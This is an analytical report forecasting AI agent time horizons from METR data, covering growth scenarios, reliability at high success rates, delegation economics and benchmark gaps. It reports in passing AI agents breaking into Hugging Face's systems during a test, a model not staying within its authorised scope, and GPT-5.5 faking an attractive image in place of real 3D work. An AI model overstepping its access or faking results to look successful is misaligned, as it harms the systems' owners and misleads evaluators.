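L is the ceiling, H0 the starting horizon and D the initial doubling time. While H is far below L, the formula gives almost the same values as the ordinary exponential, H0 × 2^(t/D). When the exponential reaches a quarter of the ceiling, the S-curve is about 20% lower. When the exponential reaches half the ceiling, the S-curve is about a third lower, or 0.58 doublings, which is roughly the standard error of a single METR measurement (0.6 doublings in the baseline projection). A forecaster would therefore get little warning from new measurements until the exponential was about one doubling short of the ceiling.

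Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to recognise early. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the table, all three curves start at 40 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the S-curve has an arbitrary ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Months from start | S-curve | Exponential | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 117 hours | 127 hours | 133 hours |
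| 12 | 296 hours | 403 hours | 576 hours |
| 18 | 570 hours | 1,280 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 24 | 810 hours | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |

After a year, the S-curve and the accelerating curve are each about half a doubling from the exponential, which is within the error of one measurement. After two years, they differ from each other by a factor of nearly 70. More models and better measurements would show sooner which curve AI progress is following, but a business that has to plan in December 2026 can't wait a year to find out.

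Neither alternative is realistic over its whole length. A time horizon has no natural maximum like 100% on an exam, so a slowdown would more likely appear as a gradually lengthening doubling time than as a fixed ceiling. The accelerating curve must fail before month 36, because by then it would have doubled infinitely many times. Forecasters need some view of what has been driving progress to choose between the two.

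### Reasons to expect slower growth

Reinforcement learning may have given AI progress a boost that companies can't repeat. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to it. A company that spends 1% of its training compute (computing power) on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold and still use only 10% of its budget. Another tenfold increase would use the whole budget, and after that reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. The post, from early 2026, forecast that companies would reach this limit within about a year.

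If the doubling time returned to seven months, the gains from the boost would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven. The forecast for the following years would be lower than if the faster pace had continued, but it would start from a much higher point.

A commenter on the same post saw signs of this pattern in METR's 80% horizons: little progress after GPT-4, a burst as reinforcement learning grew, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Later results don't fit this pattern well. Naam, who is sceptical of horizon forecasts, gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5's was 25 minutes on the old suite, or about 39 minutes if the new suite raised it by 55%, as it did GPT-5's 50% horizon. Growth from 39 minutes to four hours in about nine months is 2.6 doublings, or one every three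 and a half months. The adjustment is rough, but four hours is well within the range that METR's tasks can measure, so the suite's ceiling affects this comparison less than it would one using 50% horizons.

Progress may also depend on how fast total compute grows. *METR Time Horizons* reports that Whitfill and colleagues found that compute and time horizons had historically both grown three- to fourfold a year. If horizons follow compute one for one, and compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, horizons would also double each year, taking a 40-hour horizon to 160 hours in two years. For this reason, METR's researchers have written a paper on a slowdown in the growth of training compute.

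Recently, however, the one-for-one relation has not held. Horizons have grown about tenfold a year, but compute growth has not sped up to match. Either companies found a temporary way to get more from each chip, as the argument about reinforcement learning implies, or progress depends less on compute than it used to. Under the first explanation, progress would slow markedly as the gains run out, while under the second, a chip shortage would slow progress less.

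Money limits compute in the longer run. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. That is beyond the forecast period, but prices could rise sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in an essay described by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that compute might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years as AI systems compete for it. New data centres also need electricity, and power plants and grid connections take years to build. These constraints probably matter more for late 2028 than for 2027, because much of the capacity for the coming year is already under construction or on order.

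The cost of running an agent is a more immediate concern. Part of the recent progress comes from letting models use more computing power on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this has been the main cause. If he is right, growth should return to its pre-2024 rate once it becomes too expensive to keep increasing the computing power used per task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has disputed Ord's account.

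METR has tried to measure the cost limit directly with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

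This is one unusual task, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. Still, the example shows how an agent can be cheaper than a person on small jobs but a poor choice for large ones. A business can infer from a long time horizon that an agent could finish a project, but not that using the agent would cost less than hiring someone.

Spending inside the AI companies has grown at a rate that can't continue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, up 105%. If the median kept rising by 62% a month, it would grow more than 300-fold in a year. Prices per unit of work may fall, and OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models. But any recent progress that came from increased spending will slow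 when spending growth slows.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The main argument for faster growth is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and acknowledges that no system does this yet. Others use the term for any feedback from better models to better research. METR (2026) considers the strength of the feedback more useful than the label, in a July note on a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote. Weak feedback makes progress somewhat faster, while strong enough feedback makes each improvement bring the next one sooner, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

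The note lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training or running models. Models might also improve at research but not at much else. The researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In August 2026, METR set out to look for such an acceleration at Anthropic. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR published the results on 5 November. Its main measurement is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader judgement, quoted in the AI newsletter TheZvi, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024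 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from the use of AI. The share was probably smaller at first, since METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the whole company.

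Research depends on more than the work AI can speed up. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes research engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from compute and data. On those shares, if compute and data kept contributing at their old pace, algorithms would have to improve 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. METR's finding therefore implies a much larger effect on algorithms than the post does.

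The public can't check how METR reached its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, which is about 100 pages long. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. Mother Jones reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR also depends on the AI companies' cooperation for access.

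The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have a more substantive objection. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI remains open. This seems to conflict with METR's finding about training compute, but both could be right if the extra money went elsewhere, for example into experiments, data or staff. It could also have gone into running AI agents, which an economist would count as spending and METR would count as AI doing research. The disagreement would then be partly about labels, but it would still matter for a forecast, because an acceleration driven by Anthropic's rapidly growing budgets will fade when the budgets stop growing, while one driven by more capable models could sustain itself.

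Anthropic's acceleration may also look large because the earlier period was unusually slow. METR lists this as one reason the acceleration might be overstated, and Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public progress was catching up with competitors. OpenAI, which had less catching up to do, found a much smaller change. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate from late 2024 onwards. That is about 17% faster, although the two figures cover different periods.

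The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if no single company's growth speeds up. In an example from Todd (2026), *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined revenue growth of the leading companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. The trend in time horizons tracks whichever company is ahead, so it can also speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead. The faster trend will last only if that company keeps improving at the same rate.

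The public horizon series doesn't yet show the pace of growth doubling. The horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.9 months. It then doubled every 4.1 months to reach the reported 40 hours in November 2026. The 40-hour figure is approximate, and if the horizon were 60 hours, the doubling time would be 3.4 months instead of 4.1. Unreleased models could also explain some of the difference, because METR's estimate rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Without those models, the estimate in Anthropic's own documents was 1.7.

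Dividing today's doubling time by 1.9 would double-count any acceleration that has reached public models since October 2025, because the recent data, including the 3.6-month figure, already reflect it. The assessment is more useful for judging how likely a further acceleration is. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although its view of them changed several times during the project and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Those 12 months cover only about the first half of the period up to December 2028.

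### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security and monitoring. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in the training of OpenAI's latest models. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

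So far, such measures have been short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a better model. That delay is less than half the doubling time on the recent trend and too short to see in METR's data.

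Public calls for restraint have not clearly slowed development either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR's researchers were at Anthropic at the time, measuring how much the company had sped up. The Indian Express reports that one of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Employees of the major Western AI companies have since issued a statement asking the US government to help them manage the pace of progress. A longer and more coordinated slowdown is therefore possible, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose the idea.

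The effect of a pause on a forecast depends on whether companies stop training models or only stop releasing them. If they stop training, the curve moves later by roughly the length of the pause, or somewhat less if researchers keep improving their methods. If they keep training but don't release the results, capability continues to grow out of public view, and the measured horizon may jump at the next release. Public measurements would then show a slowdown followed by an acceleration, even though neither happened inside the company. A pause by one company makes little difference to the best available horizon if a competitor is close behind.

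A business can't benefit from using a model it can't buy. But a withheld release still matters to companies that sell competing products, because the next public model may be two steps better than the last one instead of one.

### Comparing and weighting the scenarios

The scenarios below illustrate these possibilities. Each runs for 24 months from 20 November 2026 and starts with a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. That doubling time is the figure reported in the press, and it is slightly shorter than the four months in the baseline projection.

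| Scenario | Doublings | Growth in 24 months | Horizon in November 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace unchanged | 6.7 | 102 times | 4,100 hours |
| Doubling time of 7 months after the first year | 5.0 | 33 times | 1,300 hours |
| Six-month halt, then the old pace | 5.0 | 32 times | 1,300 hours |
| Pace doubles in the second year | 10 | 1,024 times | 41,000 hours |

The halt and the slowdown lead to almost the same horizon after two years, but only by coincidence. If the halt came first, the horizon would be about three times its starting value after 12 months, compared with ten times in the slowdown. Growth would then resume at full speed, and after three years the horizon would be about 320 times its starting value, compared with about 110 times in the slowdown. Which of the two occurs therefore matters to a company signing a contract for 2029.

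A forecaster can combine the scenarios by giving each one a probability. Reasonable central values are 40% for an unchanged pace, 30% for the slowdown, 10% for the halt and 20% for the acceleration. An unchanged pace gets the most because the public series has kept roughly the same pace for two years. The slowdown is second because the arguments about reinforcement learning and cost are plausible, but the data don't yet show a slowdown. The halt gets little because actual pauses have lasted weeks. The case for the acceleration relies mainly on heavily redacted evidence from one company, and OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller effect.

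With these weights, the average number of doublings is 6.7, or growth of about 103 times, which is a sensible central value. Averaging the growth factors instead would be a mistake, because it gives 259 times, and about four-fifths of that comes from the one scenario with a 20% chance. A business usually needs the probability of reaching a particular threshold, though, which takes one more step to calculate.

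The outcome is uncertain even within a scenario. The scenarios already represent the error in the baseline projection's estimated trend, so including that error again would count it twice. Over two years, future shocks contribute a variance of 2 and the two measurements contribute 0.72, for a standard deviation of 1.65 doublings.

A horizon of 2,000 hours is 5.64 doublings above 40 hours. If the pace is unchanged, the expected value is 6.67 doublings, so the threshold is 0.62 standard deviations below it and the chance of reaching it is 73%. The same calculation gives 36% for the slowdown, 35% for the halt and nearly 100% for the acceleration. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives:

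0.4 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.63

Someone who expects a slowdown might instead use weights of 25%, 50%, 15% and 10%, in the same order. Someone more impressed by the Anthropic assessment might use 35%, 15%, 10% and 40%.

| Measured horizon in November 2028 | Central weights | Leaning towards slowdown | Leaning towards acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 500 hours | 91% | 86% | 94% |
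| At least 2,000 hours | 63% | 51% | 74% |
| At least 10,000 hours | 28% | 17% | 44% |

The three sets of weights give almost the same probability of reaching a horizon of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, but at 10,000 hours the highest probability is more than twice the lowest. A manager whose plans depend on a 500-hour horizon therefore doesn't need to resolve most of the argument about acceleration. If her plan requires 10,000 hours, her estimate of its chances depends mostly on how much weight she gives to a single scenario.

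## From 50% success to the reliability a business needs

The projected horizons are task lengths at which agents fail half the time, and few businesses would delegate work at that failure rate. If an agent prepares a hundred supplier payments and gets fifty wrong, somebody has to check all hundred to find the errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that METR chose the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate robustly, and that useful work may require a success rate of 80%, 99% or much higher.

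A business therefore has to work out what success rate its process needs and how long a task can be before agents fall below that rate. That length is always shorter than the 50% horizon, but estimates of how much shorter vary widely.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord proposed the simplest way to convert between success levels. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human task time. It has to get through all the minutes to succeed, so the chances multiply. An agent with even odds on a two-hour task has a one-in-four chance on a four-hour task and one in eight on a six-hour task. The 50% horizon, h50, then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

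P(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. Ord suggests this happens because a long task is a chain of subtasks in which any single failure ruins the whole, and because agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Setting P(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

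t = h50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80%, the multiplier is 0.32. As a check, the chance of succeeding at three stretches in a row, at 80% each, is 0.8³, or 51%. The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the press figure for November 2026. The last two columns show how much later each stricter horizon reaches the same length as the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if h50 is 40 hours | Lag in doublings | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
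| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 95% | 0.074 | 3 hours | 3.8 | 14 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 34 months |

Under this model, agents would do week-long tasks with 99% reliability in about September 2028. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten, which adds another 3.3 doublings, or a year. Ord, who used the older doubling time of seven months, put the lag between 50% and 99% success at about four years.

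The lag stays fixed only if horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. METR's first paper provides some evidence that they do, with doubling times of 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but has not measured it.

### How well the model fits

METR's published pairs of horizons allow a simple test. The first three rows come from the older task suite. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam.

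| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, from METR's curve | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 4 hours | at least 5 hours |

The constant rate is too optimistic in every row, by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.5. METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the test is weaker than it looks.

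The constant rate also errs in the other direction on long tasks. For GPT-5 on eight-hour tasks it predicts 9% success, against 26% from the logistic curve. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, the constant rate gives way to a formula with one more parameter, after a reanalysis of METR's data changed Ord's mind:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^k)

This is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Every AI model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, with most near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

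The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve. On a logistic curve, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is (ln 99 divided by ln 4). If the 80% horizon is two doublings below the 50% horizon (a quarter of its length), the 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings below, which makes the lag 24 months instead of 22. The lag is 29 months using GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, and 41 months using Claude Opus 4.5's.

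The 41 months probably reflect noise in the data. Fithian tested the curves by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting results on the rest. Logistic curves with the same steepness for all AI systems predicted better than METR's separate curves on 11 of 12 measures, so much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is likely noise. The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is also sensitive to method. For GPT-5, it is 0.18 in METR's figures but 0.29 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which used the same task suite but selected and weighted the runs somewhat differently.

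On the newer suite, Zhao's fits put the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less for nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The original ratio of 0.32 is therefore too generous for most recent models, and 22 months is best treated as the short end of the range:

| Curve | 99% horizon if h50 is 40 hours | Lag behind the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 22 months |
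| Logistic, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one | 24 minutes | 24 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 37 months |

The curves nearly agree at 50% and 80%, where METR has data, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible a priori, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". When planning, a business can reasonably allow two to three years for the step from 50% to 99%.

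Zhao shows that a k below 1 doesn't establish that an agent becomes more dependable as a job goes on, so it doesn't justify relaxing supervision after the first hour. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of sixteen hours. The agent fails 27% of all one-hour tasks. Between eight-hour and nine-hour tasks, however, success drops only from 36% to 34%, because the agent already fails nearly all the eight-hour tasks with the shorter half-life. The combined hourly failure rate therefore falls with task length, even though the rate within each task stays constant.

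Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao found no model whose runs clearly showed the failure rate falling as a task went on, and for the five strongest models on the older suite, the runs were evidence against such a fall. That evidence depends on assumptions the data can't verify. On the newer suite, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. These findings don't justify lighter supervision late in a job.

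### Why nobody publishes a 99% horizon

An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 varied tasks in a row. A perfect score on 300 tasks of similar length would therefore be just enough to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that an agent's success rate is at least 99%. METR estimates in its January note on the limits of time horizons that this requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, but the whole TH1.1 suite has only 228.

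The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them have a broken scorer or an impossible instruction, a perfect agent scores 98% and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The same faults would hardly affect a measured 50% horizon.

METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Extending the logistic curve implied by GPT-5's pair of horizons gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, and doing the same for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 7 seconds. Seven seconds is implausibly short as the limit of dependable work for the best model of late 2025. The figure mainly results from using a curve fitted to the middle of the range to estimate its edge.

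Uncertainty about how long tasks take people adds to the problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that carries this uncertainty through to the results. In it, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change a 22-month lag by about two months at most. The choice of curve makes a much larger difference, at 15 months.

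Some businesses are better placed than METR to measure reliability. A department that handles 300 insurance claims a week can measure the success rate on its own claims directly, without a curve, because it only cares about tasks of that length. That isn't possible for a company that wants a 99% success rate on month-long engineering projects, because it will never have 300 of them to test.

### Retries and repeated runs

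Retries would not have helped GPT-5 with the third of tasks near its 50% horizon that it never solved. If failures were random, with a 50% chance of success each time, a business could raise reliability by running the agent again. Two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time, and four would do so 94% of the time. The table compares random failures with GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the third of tasks where its results varied.

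| Attempts | At least one success, random failures | At least one success, GPT-5's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% |

Agents resemble the right-hand column more than the middle one. Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs in METR's data, where one AI system attempts the same task several times. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

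The same pattern makes agents more consistent than their average success rate suggests. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the horizon at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. If the failure rate were constant and the runs independent, the ordinary horizon would be four times as long as this one. In METR's data it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, averaged across models. If that ratio still holds for the newest models, a model with an ordinary horizon of 40 hours has a horizon of about 17 hours for four successes in a row, which puts the stricter measure four to five months behind.

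Some of the agreement between runs could come from the test setup, because runs launched together share the same servers and settings. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear difference in agreement, although this comparison would often have missed a modest one.

A business can manage consistent failures more easily than random ones if it can tell in advance which kinds of case the agent handles, because it can then delegate those and keep the rest. Running a few trials of each kind is a start but provides only weak evidence. Six passes out of six rule out only success rates below 61%, at 95% confidence.

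### When to delegate

How reliable an agent must be depends on what its mistakes cost and how many of them somebody catches. Let V be the value of a correct result, usually what it would cost to have a person do the job. R is the cost of running the agent and C the cost of checking its output. The check misses a share m of faulty results, and each fault that gets through causes a net loss L. Delegation pays when:

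p × V > R + C + (1 − p) × m × L

Rearranging gives the lowest success rate at which it pays:

p* = (R + C + m × L) / (V + m × L)

If the checker catches a faulty result, a person does the job as before, so the only extra cost is R plus C. The running cost matters on long jobs, where METR's expenditure horizons suggest that an agent can cost more than a person.

Reconciling a supplier's statement with the company's own ledger is an office process that is cheap to check. Suppose it takes a clerk an hour, at a cost of $40, and the agent costs $2 to run. Checking costs $3, because the balances either match or don't, and it misses 2% of faulty results. An error that gets through costs $500 to sort out, so m × L is $10. The required success rate is (2 + 3 + 10) / (40 + 10), or 30%, so the agent would be worth using even if it failed more than half the time.

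The same rule applies to retrying after a failure. If failures are random and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt is worth paying for. If they follow GPT-5's pattern, the agent never solves two-thirds of the tasks it fails once, so a second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time. That is below 30%, so the clerk should take over after one failure.

A customs declaration also costs $40 of a clerk's time, but sending out a faulty one costs an average of $5,000 in fines and delays. A fifteen-minute check costs $10 and misses 20% of faulty declarations, so m × L is $1,000. The required success rate is (2 + 10 + 1,000) / (40 + 1,000), or 97.3%. The rule should also allow for human mistakes. If the clerk's errors cost the company an average of $10 per declaration, V rises to $50 and the required success rate falls to 96.4%.

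A more thorough check lowers the required success rate much more. If a $25 check misses only 2% of faulty declarations, the required rate falls to 91%. This check costs $15 more per declaration and prevents an extra $900 of expected loss per faulty one, so it is the better choice unless the agent succeeds more than 98.3% of the time.

The required success rates translate into the 50% horizon an agent would need on one-hour tasks:

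| Process | Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciliation | 30% | 35 minutes | 26 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Customs, thorough check | 91% | 7 hours | 10 hours | 26 hours |
| Customs, quick check | 97.3% | 25 hours | 36 hours | 220 hours |
| Customs, no check | 99.2% | 92 hours | 130 hours | 1,900 hours |

A 40-hour horizon is long enough for reconciliation and for customs work with a thorough check on all three curves. For customs work with the quick check, it is long enough on two curves and far too short on the third. It is too short for unchecked declarations on all three. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, unchecked declarations would become worthwhile around the end of March 2027 with a constant failure rate, but only in July 2028 with the Weibull curve. A company planning to drop its checks can't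 determine that date by studying METR's 50% horizons more closely, and is better off measuring how often its own checkers find a mistake.

These dates also assume that the trend in METR's software tasks holds for office work. Naam reports that the task horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

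## From benchmark tasks to a company's own work

An agent that finishes half of the 40-hour tasks in METR's suite may do much worse on a 40-hour job in an accounts department. The gap depends on how closely the job resembles METR's tasks and on who judges whether the agent did it properly. Tests built from paid work give some idea of its size, as do the figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of agents.

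### What benchmark tasks leave out

In his critique, Witkin quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of five systematic differences between their benchmark tasks and real ones. A program scores every benchmark task, so few are open-ended or call for judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the result. Little in the task changes unless the agent changes it.

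Renewing a company's property insurance differs in all five ways. The broker negotiates, the quotes expire, and the finance director has only half an hour to answer questions. One wrong figure in the declaration can void the cover. No program can check whether the company chose the right policy, and directors may disagree about the choice for years.

Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that what needs doing may be unclear, and that goals can change along the way. Marcus objects to judging software engineers' work by jobs of a day or two, because an engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

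Kwa and colleagues also broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task of a minute or more on them. No model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result. That is a fair point about how well the models performed, although they date from early 2025 or before. Kwa and colleagues also found that models had improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. If that continues, messiness will delay when agents can do a job but won't slow their rate of improvement.

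Some benchmark tasks may also be easier for a model than they look because it has seen the answers, an advantage it doesn't have with a company's own files. According to Witkin, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He matched 35 of the task families in METR's original suite to the published list and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks.

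### Other fields and other graders

In July 2025, METR compared fields by converting the results of nine other benchmarks into time horizons. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer by clicking and typing on screen, as an office worker does, were 40 to 100 times shorter. The fields improved at similar rates, except for self-driving cars, where progress was slower. If horizons double every four months, a field that starts 40 to 100 times lower reaches any given length 21 to 27 months later. The gap for computer use may well have changed since, so these figures are more useful as a warning about how far fields can differ than as a correction to apply today.

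An AI's measured success rate can depend as much on how its work is graded as on the field. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR's researchers reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, they found none of it ready to use as is. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards for code quality. Most of these faults were repairable, so the work still had some value, but a company that counted passed tests as finished jobs would have overestimated its savings.

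Naam argues that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut work, even within computer science, because they have to be scored mechanically. He credits METR with understanding this and trying to correct it.

### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index does not use automatic scoring. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 freelance projects, which Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, collected from 358 verified freelancers. The work includes architecture, product design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, and the projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. In one, the agent has to turn a scanned cadastral plan, site photographs and measurements into a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the bathroom.

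Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

| Agent | Automation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Best agent at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

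In about eight months, the best score rose more than sixfold, and the number of acceptable projects rose from 6 to 35. The evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects because the US government restricted access to the model before they finished. If it had failed all the others, its score would still have been 14.6%. The sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, which is small compared with its lead.

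These scores are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. At $50 an hour, the average project would take about 12 hours. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model from the same spring, at 16 hours or more. An agent with that horizon should complete over half of 12-hour tasks, but Fable 5 completed about one in six projects. The comparison is crude because projects vary greatly in price and many require professional graphics software, which METR's suite does not test.

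The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI judges could replace its human evaluators. The AI judges ranked the AI models correctly but scored them far too generously, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its score from the human evaluators and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. To judge an architect's 3D model, an evaluator has to open it in the right program and inspect it, which is what current agents are worst at. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and a judge who looked only at that picture would have missed the flaws in the actual 3D model.

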